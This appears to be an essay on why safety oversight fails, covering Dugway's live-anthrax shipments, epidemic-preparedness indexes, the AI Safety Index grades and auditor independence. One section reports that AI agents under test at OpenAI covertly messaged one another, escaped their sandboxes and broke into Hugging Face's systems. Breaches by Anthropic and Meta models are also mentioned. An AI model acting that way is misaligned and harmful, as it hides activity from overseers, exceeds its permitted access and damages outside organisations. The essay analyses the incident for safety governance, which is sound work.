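The new test allows a rough estimate of how good the old one was. If 20% of batches failed the old test and about half of those that passed were also contaminated, then about 61% of all batches contained live spores, and the old test caught a third of them. This estimate assumes that the 33 surviving batches were typical, ignores the effect of extra radiation, and counts any spores that recovered in storage as misses.

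### Warnings that Dugway explained away

In 2007 Dugway sent live anthrax to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A worker testing the batch had seen anthrax growing in one tube, thrown the tube away and certified the rest, Army Times reports. By 2009 federal regulators had concluded that the violation would have warranted a $500,000 fine at a private laboratory. They sent Dugway a letter instead, because a fine would only have moved money from one part of the government to another. Dugway's staff disputed some of the findings, and its commander did not order a full investigation.

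In 2010 Dugway made an unauthorised shipment of more botulinum toxin than the rules allowed, then reported two similar shipments. These errors caused it to fail an Army inspection in 2011. The colonel in command emailed his superiors to play them down, although regulators said they had always considered them serious. Early in 2011 a report on a nerve agent accident warned of a "relaxed attitude" in one of Dugway's chemical laboratories. Managers disciplined staff there but did not ask whether the biological laboratories had the same problem. The colonel, by then a brigadier general, told USA Today that he could not comment on the Army's investigation but supported efforts to close the gaps in handling dangerous materials.

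Each incident had an explanation that made it seem isolated. The Livermore anthrax had been treated with a chemical rather than radiation, the toxin shipments looked like paperwork errors, and the nerve agent belonged to another laboratory. No single incident would have made a manager doubt the certificates for irradiated anthrax, but together they suggested that Dugway did not reliably know what it was shipping.

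Outside checks did not make up for this. The U.S. Army found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to do less work with dangerous pathogens while inspectors were there. Inspectors read written procedures and checked the building's condition, but did not review how the laboratory produced killed anthrax. National Geographic (2016) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found similar weaknesses across military laboratories, including missed inspections and uncorrected faults.

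### What the Army concluded

The Army's investigators interviewed 69 witnesses and finished their report in December 2015. They found no single cause and too little evidence to hold any person or institution directly responsible for the shipments. But they found a "culture of complacency" going back to at least 2008, and they named 12 people whom the Army should consider holding accountable. They also blamed gaps in the science of killing anthrax, staff cuts that left people with extra duties, and underfunded quality control. They could not say that better management would have prevented the shipments.

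Normalisation describes only part of what happened at Dugway. The July reviewers wrote that staff "appear to have followed their own protocols correctly" and blamed the protocols, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). But by December the Army had evidence that some staff had manipulated or carelessly produced the records behind the death certificates. Manipulating a safety record is rule-breaking, whatever the motive. Normalisation better describes the managers, who saw one incident after another and kept concluding that nothing was seriously wrong.

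A Pentagon official told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the four military laboratories still had 96 batches available to test, and that only 17 were contaminated, all from Dugway. Dugway had 33 of the batches, so about half of its batches were contaminated. The other three laboratories' 63 batches were all clean, which puts their contamination rate below about 5%. All four laboratories often worked outside the conditions that experiments had validated, so gaps in the science cannot fully explain Dugway's higher rate. But Dugway also produced far more anthrax and tested less of each batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complacency.

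The shipments began in 2004, four years before the earliest complacency that the Army could document, so poor methods may have been enough to start the problem. The habit of explaining incidents away helps account for why it lasted until an outside company noticed. GAO did not check the quality of the Army's investigation, but found in 2018 that the Pentagon had carried out 18 of 35 recommendations with no way to measure whether they worked.

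### Who knew what at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had been leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service since May, and had also found ways to get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from the company's longer technical report.

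| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out the shared service | Staff blocked one known security hole, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
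| 19 July | A second alert pointed to misuse of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and the next day they linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

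OpenAI had tested the sandbox and considered it validated, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. The company also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but these covered only many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, not these evaluations. OpenAI had deliberately reduced other safeguards to see what the models could do, so the evaluations had little protection if the isolation failed. OpenAI does not explain why it left the monitors off. Its staff may have thought that the sandbox made them unnecessary.

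OpenAI now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it had learned from investigating the incident. Staff had already noticed the message board twice without stopping the evaluations, so another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had acted differently.

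The choice of tasks may have made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and some of these may have had no known solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that could not solve a task honestly could do little except give up or look for another way, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

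Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's breaches happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Similar failures at three companies suggest that AI companies commonly trusted sandboxes too much. Barkett and colleagues argue that a new field can normalise a risk in this way without anyone breaking a rule, because when there is no mature standard, whatever most companies do becomes the standard.

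### How well OpenAI fits the pattern

The decision of 27 June most closely resembles *Challenger*. Staff investigated something that was not supposed to happen, judged it tolerable and carried on. Lost information better explains the decision to restart in July, because the leaders responsible did not know what colleagues had seen in May. Both decisions came within about two months of the first message, whereas NASA flew with damaged O-rings for more than four years, which gave its engineers much longer to get used to the damage.

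Evidence for the other mechanisms is weaker. OpenAI competes hard with other developers, but nothing it has published about the incident shows that a deadline influenced the decision to continue. Independent oversight did not weaken either, since no regulator was supervising these evaluations.

The published record may be too thin to reveal more. Vaughan could reach her conclusions because she had engineers' memos and interviews, which showed what people believed at each stage. OpenAI has said little about why its staff made their decisions. A critic complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that the company's report didn't explain its employees' reasoning, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed some matters.

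For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, so their report cannot settle what managers knew in May and June.

OpenAI's own assessment also varies. In the passage of its technical report that Axios quotes, the company says that, with hindsight, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, it says that they should have, which, unlike the first wording, is an admission that staff made a mistake.

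### Two papers on AI and past disasters

Barkett and colleagues make the bolder claim that all four mechanisms are operating at once in the leading AI companies. They argue that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to ask for stricter standards for the next one, even though it is more capable. They think the erosion of oversight may have gone furthest, because the expertise needed to judge new models builds up inside the companies that make them.

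They acknowledge that this proves little, because a company could revise its policies and lose researchers whether it was normalising risk or learning under difficult conditions. They suggest looking at what prompts each revision. Changing the rules after discovering something about safety would suggest that the company is learning, while changing them in response to competitors would suggest that it is normalising risk.

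By this test, the recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic cited both its competitors and its ambiguous thresholds when it dropped its commitment to pause. OpenAI was responding to new safety information when it delayed training and tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach. But the breach also damaged OpenAI's reputation and alarmed politicians, so the two motives are hard to separate even in this case.

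Barkett and colleagues also propose studying what former employees say. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders left OpenAI and criticised it publicly in 2024. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. According to the paper, several such accounts describe standards gradually declining over a series of releases in which nothing visibly went wrong.

Accounts from 2024 have a great advantage over those written after a disaster, because the people who gave them did not know what would happen in 2026. Like the interviews with ethics staff, they probably overrepresent people with grievances, and former colleagues may agree because they discussed the same worries at work. Comparing the accounts with dated internal records would be more convincing than counting how many agree.

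Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from some of the same disasters. They argue that accidents usually arise from a combination of technical and organisational conditions, and that looking for a single root cause is often a mistake. The Hugging Face breach supports this, because it resulted from unknown software flaws, missing monitors, unsolvable tasks and a report that did not reach the right people. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the breach or limited the damage.

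The breach fits less well with Kroll and colleagues' view of AI risk. They reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from how people, organisations and technology interact. But OpenAI's agents searched for ways out of their sandboxes and took actions that no person had directed. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. Unlike the O-rings in NASA's shuttle, AI agents can look for gaps in the precautions around them. Investigators therefore have to study the models as well as the company. The fact that a sandbox contained last year's models is also weak evidence that it will contain more capable ones.

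Barkett and colleagues accept that AI developers know much more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, which is a difference in the developers' favour. They argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to show.

### Disasters that did not happen

A basic weakness of disaster studies is that they start from organisations that failed. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to failure.

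Suppose that 1% of organisations doing dangerous work will have a disaster, and that 90% of those show all four mechanisms. If 80% of the safe organisations show them too, finding them in a company raises its estimated chance of a disaster only from 1% to 1.1%. If only 20% of the safe ones do, the estimate rises to 4.3%. Nobody knows the true figure for safe organisations. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined, from healthcare to railways. They take this as a sign that the pattern is general, which would also make it less useful for identifying which organisation will fail next.

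Hindsight can also make a disaster look more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975) that people who are told how a historical event turned out judge that outcome to have been more likely than people who aren't told. Kroll and colleagues write that the risks behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand. Some were, but an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the one important memo from thousands. The alert of 27 June looks damning in a report about the breach, but OpenAI has not said how many other alerts its on-call staff handled that month, or how many of those were harmless.

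One way to correct for hindsight is to ask whether an event broke a standard the organisation had set before anyone knew the outcome. The O-ring damage did, because the design allowed for none. So did the live anthrax that Dugway's worker saw in 2007, because the test was meant to detect it. OpenAI had also cut off internet access for the agents its staff saw online in late May, so they could tell something was wrong without knowing about Hugging Face.

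## What preparedness rankings and company safety grades measure

Unlike disaster investigators, people who build rankings compare many organisations before a disaster, including those where nothing has gone wrong. The best-known rankings in biosecurity compare countries' readiness for epidemics, and those in AI compare companies' safety practices. COVID-19 tested the country rankings, but no similar event has tested the company grades.

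### How weights can reverse a ranking

Most rankings use a composite score, a single number that combines several indicators, usually as a weighted average. Whoever builds the score chooses the weights, and that choice can decide who ranks first. Suppose a team gives two countries scores out of 100 on each of three indicators.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic plans and laws | 90 | 60 |
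| Laboratory capacity | 70 | 70 |
| Access to healthcare | 40 | 80 |
| Composite with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 74 | 67 |
| Composite with weights of 20%, 30% and 50% | 59 | 73 |

The countries tie on laboratories, so their ranking depends only on the weights given to plans and access. A leads by 30 points on plans and B leads by 40 on access, so A comes first only if plans get more than four-thirds the weight of access. With equal weights, B wins by 70 to 67. The right weights depend on how many deaths plans, laboratories and access each prevent, which hardly anyone knows before a pandemic.

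A country that does at least as well as another on every indicator will rank at least as high, whatever the weights. An average can conceal that a country lacks something essential. A country with perfect plans, perfect laboratories and no healthcare would score 67 with equal weights, the same as A. If the team multiplied the indicators instead of adding them, that country would score zero.

### What law schools did to rise

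Publishing a ranking can change the organisations in it. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder (2007) used "reactivity" to mean people changing their behaviour because they are being measured. They interviewed staff at American law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year.

They described two ways this happens. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Surveys of academics, lawyers and judges made up 40% of a law school's score, but few respondents knew much about most of the schools, so they could fall back on the previous year's ranking. A small drop in rank that was partly due to chance could then become permanent as good applicants went elsewhere. The other is commensuration, which means putting very different qualities on one numerical scale. A school that trained lawyers for poor rural areas could not show this on the scale, so it had less reason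 to keep doing it.

Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, because the magazine did not then count part-time students' scores. Some gave short-term jobs to their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rate. Careers staff tracked down former students to record their jobs, which left less time to advise current ones. Many deans thought the ranking was a poor measure but did these things anyway, because their schools would lose students if they fell in it.

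How governments and companies respond to being ranked therefore depends on whether anyone punishes a low rank and on which changes are easiest to make. For example, a government that wants to look better prepared for an epidemic can write a plan much faster than it can train nurses.

### Two scores for epidemic preparedness

The Global Health Security Index was published in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, whose researchers used only public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. The questions covered preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, the health system, compliance with international agreements, and wider risks such as political instability. Many were about whether a law, plan or facility existed.

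*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* describes the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation as a voluntary process, led by national governments with WHO support, to assess whether they can carry out the International Health Regulations. A government first rates its own capacities from 1 to 5. A team of outside experts then visits and discusses the scores with the government. The visitors can see more than a researcher reading documents abroad, but they need the government's cooperation.

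The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index with 83.5 out of 100, although it ranked near the bottom for access to healthcare. The average country scored about 40. By the end of 2020, the United States had recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, and many people concluded that the index was worthless.

### The early correlations

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths, though they should have had fewer if the scores measured preparedness. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO's Joint External Evaluation, so the scores accounted for only about 10% and 14% of the variation. Neither score predicted how quickly countries detected their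 first case.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.82, although different people had produced them by different methods. Two measures that both give credit for plans and laboratories will agree even if neither captures what keeps people alive, so the correlation does not confirm that both were accurate.

A count made in mid-2020 compared countries at very different stages of the epidemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom for longer. Early on, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was 0.52, an even more perverse result, with high scorers having more deaths. The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, with high scorers having fewer deaths, although the scores had not changed. A likely explanation for the early correlation is that the virus first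 reached the richer and better-connected countries of western Europe, which also tended to score well.

### Uncounted deaths and older populations

Two other problems distorted the comparisons by making well-prepared countries look worse. The more basic one is that countries can report only the COVID-19 deaths they detect. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* put excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times, at 14.83 million for 2020 and 2021. That was 2.74 times the number of COVID-19 deaths countries reported. The gap ranged from small to enormous across countries.

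*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined this gap for the first wave and concluded that most of the unexplained deaths were probably caused directly by the virus. Detection was the only component of the index that its statistical methods consistently linked to the gap. A table of official deaths can therefore penalise a country for being good at detection, which the index rewards.

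Age is the other problem, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people and rich countries have more of them. Suppose that in every country the virus kills one in 100 people over 65 and one in 5,000 younger people. A country where 20% of people are over 65 will have about 2,160 deaths per million, and one where 3% are will have about 490. The older country looks more than four times worse, though people of the same age face the same risk in both. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* adjusts for this by applying each country's death rates by age to one standard population.

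The American record looks less extreme after such corrections but still poor. According to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, The Economist's estimates of excess deaths per million were high for the United States but higher for Russia, Mexico, Turkey, India and many other countries in eastern Europe and Latin America.

### What survives of the criticism

Ledesma and colleagues (2023, BMJ Global Health) corrected for both under-reporting and age. To correct for under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. To correct for age, they divided each country's estimate by the number of deaths it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the rate seen in a reference country. They then compared these ratios with index scores, controlling for national income because rich countries might do better for reasons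 unrelated to preparedness. Countries with higher scores had lower ratios, the reverse of the early finding.

However, the result did not hold with excess death estimates from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. None of these sources is conclusive, because almost half of all countries lack the records needed to track excess deaths and researchers fill the gaps with statistical models. The countries without records probably differ from the others in relevant ways, including how prepared they are. Several of the paper's authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative or had helped build the index, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

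The claim that better-prepared countries fared worse is unsupported, because it came from counting too early, missing deaths and ignoring age. But the index hasn't been shown to be a good predictor either. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found similarly mixed results for the WHO scores in 96 countries. The scores had limited value for predicting COVID-19 deaths, but countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from other infectious diseases. Wealth could explain some of that, because rich countries can afford both laboratories and clean water.

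Even a perfect count of a country's capacities would not show whether its leaders use them. The index's creators fairly made this point in defence of the American score, but it also limits what anyone should infer from first place. A WHO review of the International Health Regulations concluded that much of their content was sound but that countries had not put enough of it into practice, a clear case of decoupling. Checking whether a country has a plan does not show whether the country has put it into practice.

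### Grading AI companies

The most prominent scorecard for AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (latest edition July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in the domains they knew about, using letter grades. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

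| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
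| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The other three domains are existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The order of the top three hardly depends on the weights. Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in risk assessment, a difference the letter grades don't show, so it could come first if that domain had nearly all the weight. The weights matter much more lower in the ranking. If the institute had counted only risk assessment and safety frameworks, xAI would have come fifth instead of seventh.

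Small differences in score can also change a company's overall grade or rank. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of another C+. If one expert had raised one of its domain grades by a full letter, OpenAI would probably have kept its C+. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though Alibaba Cloud's letter grades are at least as good in all six domains, because companies with the same letter can have different underlying averages.

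Comparisons between editions also need care, because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use this time, and the panel gained a member. Both new indicators are in the domain on current harms, where xAI got an F, so they may explain part of xAI's fall.

### How much rests on published documents

The Future of Life Institute says its evidence is primarily public documents but does not say what percentage. Companies could add to this by answering a 35-question survey, and five of the nine did. By a rough count, 15 of the 37 indicators depend on disclosure. All ten in the information-sharing domain concern what a company publishes, reports, signs or says in public. The four on safety frameworks assess published policies, and one other assesses how openly a company describes its whistleblowing system.

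Two of the 15 measures have an obvious weakness. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company that disagrees with the statement loses credit because of a policy opinion, whatever its safety practices.

The remaining indicators depend less on what companies choose to publish. They include scores on outside safety benchmarks, lawsuits over deaths and self-harm, and news reports of incidents. Reviewers marked xAI down because people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of children. But companies can still omit damaging information from their reports, and the institute had to assume that official reports were true. It did not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because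 they rarely disclose this. It also acknowledged that its approach may undervalue safety culture, which is important but hard to document.

The panel's reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, so they could discount an impressive document that they thought lacked substance. This discretion also makes the grades hard to reproduce, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

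### Did the companies respond?

The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and there is some evidence that companies have disclosed more since the grading began. When an earlier edition of the grades appeared, OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža. By summer 2026, Anthropic had published one too. But California had meanwhile passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers, which would also have given a company reason to write down its policy.

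Other improvements also have competing explanations. Five companies published or expanded safety frameworks, which the institute linked to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after running more evaluations and adding detail to its framework, but reviewers associated its change in attitude with new leadership.

The institute found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The panel seems to care about such pledges most, yet a company could rank highly relative to the others without keeping its pledge.

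Low grades do not seem to have put much pressure on the companies that received them. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, so its objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer can stop users from training the safeguards away. The objection does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, since neither requires a closed model.

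Law schools reacted strongly to rankings because applicants chose between schools partly by rank. Few people seem to choose a chatbot by its developer's safety grade. If large customers or governments began to use the grades in their purchasing, companies would have a stronger reason both to improve their grades and to game them, and the easiest response would be to publish policies.

No evidence so far shows that the index has changed how any company builds or tests a model. Researchers could look for an effect by checking whether companies improved the graded practices more than similar practices that the institute doesn't grade.

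### The case for scorecards

A scorecard can be useful without predicting disasters, because it shows which basic precautions are missing. Four of the nine companies had no published safety framework. Reviewers also found that none of the nine had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. These findings don't depend on how the scorecard weights its categories, and a company can refute one by producing the missing document or trial. The country index also showed a weakness before the pandemic by rating American access to healthcare poorly, but the United States' first place overall drew more attention.

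Outsiders also gain a common set of facts. Companies had announced the changes to their pause pledges separately, often inside long policy documents. Setting the changes side by side made the retreat easy to see, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported it in the headline. A legislator who wants to know whether voluntary promises are enough can learn more from that comparison than from any company's grade.

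Scorecards are imperfect, but without them readers often have only the companies' own descriptions of themselves. Readers who know that the grades partly measure openness can allow for it, and openness has some value of its own, because critics cannot find faults in a policy they have never seen. But a purchaser or regulator may mistake the overall grade for a measure of risk.

Events soon after publication showed why that would be a mistake. The index appeared on 7 July 2026, with OpenAI in the lead on risk assessment, and four days later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar breaches, were also in the top four. The high-ranked companies have very capable models, run risky tests on them and sometimes report what goes wrong, while companies that do little testing have fewer incidents to disclose. The breaches therefore don't prove that good grades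 are worthless, just as the deaths of early 2020 didn't prove that preparedness was harmful.

The reviewers' finding about internal use was more informative than the grade. They noticed that outside testing of an OpenAI model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company, and they recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. They were worried about employees' use of the model rather than about agents escaping from a test, but they were right that OpenAI was paying too little attention to what its models could do before release.

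## How the choice and payment of auditors affects what they report

When the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in July 2026, its reviewers concluded that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. At least four of the nine had already let outsiders examine their internal practices, so this conclusion depends on what counts as independent. Independence has four parts, and an auditor can have some without the others.

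| Part | Question | What can go wrong if the inspected company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who picks the auditor and can replace it? | The company picks a lenient one |
| Payment | Who pays, and can the fee depend on the result? | The auditor softens the report to keep the contract |
| Access | Who decides what the auditor sees? | The auditor reports honestly but never sees the problem |
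| Publication | Who decides what outsiders can read? | Bad findings stay private |

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor selection and payment comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

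Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

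The safeguards had little effect. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge that price only by skipping some of the measurements.

To check the auditors' readings, the researchers hired engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings suspiciously close to it, but the engineers found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 84% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with about 56% of the engineers'. At least a third of the readings that auditors reported as legal must therefore have been false.

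### What changed when plants could no longer choose

All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat took part. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
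3. The college engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Of the readings reported as legal, the minimum share that was false fell from about a third to about 8%.

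Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very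 dirty plants under the old system account for part of the measured difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowered the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The changes probably reinforced one another. For example, suppose a false report is worth *G* to an auditor in future business, and the chance of a repeat measurement is 20%. Lying is then profitable on average unless getting caught costs the auditor more than 5*G*. If the plant cannot choose its next auditor, *G* shrinks, so the same checks deter more lying.

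### How far the result applies to AI and laboratories

The experiment depended on measuring the same thing twice. This is partly possible in AI and biosecurity, where a second team can rerun a test of an AI model or watch a laboratory's staff clean up another mock spill. But nobody can check an evaluator's judgement that the risk of a catastrophe is very low by measuring the risk again. Paying evaluators for accuracy on that question would in practice mean paying them to agree with other evaluators, who may share their mistakes.

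Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms that could do each other's work. But only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and each needs time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields should stay with a client for longer than a year. They expect reputation to matter more in a market with few auditors, but note that reputation was not enough to keep financial reporting reliable in the United States.

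Finally, the regulator was willing to punish plants, and had cut off the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the experiment. An honest report on an AI model puts pressure on its developer mainly through the developer's own policies and the public's reaction, so better reporting might have less effect in AI.

The US government already selects and pays the inspectors of laboratories that handle select agents, although the inspectors work for agencies that own some of these laboratories. Random repeat visits would be the most useful part of the Gujarat system to copy there, because they would show what the first inspectors had missed.

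Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not hold in other industries, and that even in Gujarat the effect could fade if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors. But it is hard to dismiss their central finding that the same audit firms, using the same instruments, reported very different things depending on who had chosen and paid them.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

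The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the company under inspection has most of the expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long delegated some of its work to manufacturers' employees. It used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to do this work, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

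The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Both involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch, and the FAA did not fully understand the change.

The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result he considered catastrophic. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

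These engineers had excellent access, but Boeing selected and paid them. Government inspectors did not always do better. Boeing admitted to prosecutors in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training 737 MAX pilots needed. Boeing did not select or pay those staff, but they relied on it for information. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Selecting and paying inspectors independently is therefore not enough if the company controls what they learn or influences their managers.

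There is a reasonable case for delegation. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines became extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of this work. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer selects, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with that person's work. This gave the government more say over selection while preserving the engineers' access.

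### How METR came to work inside Anthropic

AI companies also know far more about their products than anyone who inspects them. METR examined their models for several years under informal arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it some non-public access and free computing, but that it had no formal agreements guaranteeing access.

Access grew when Anthropic began asking METR to review its written arguments about risk. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models and a draft of the company's internal critique, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's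 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on five passages missing from the public version of the earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

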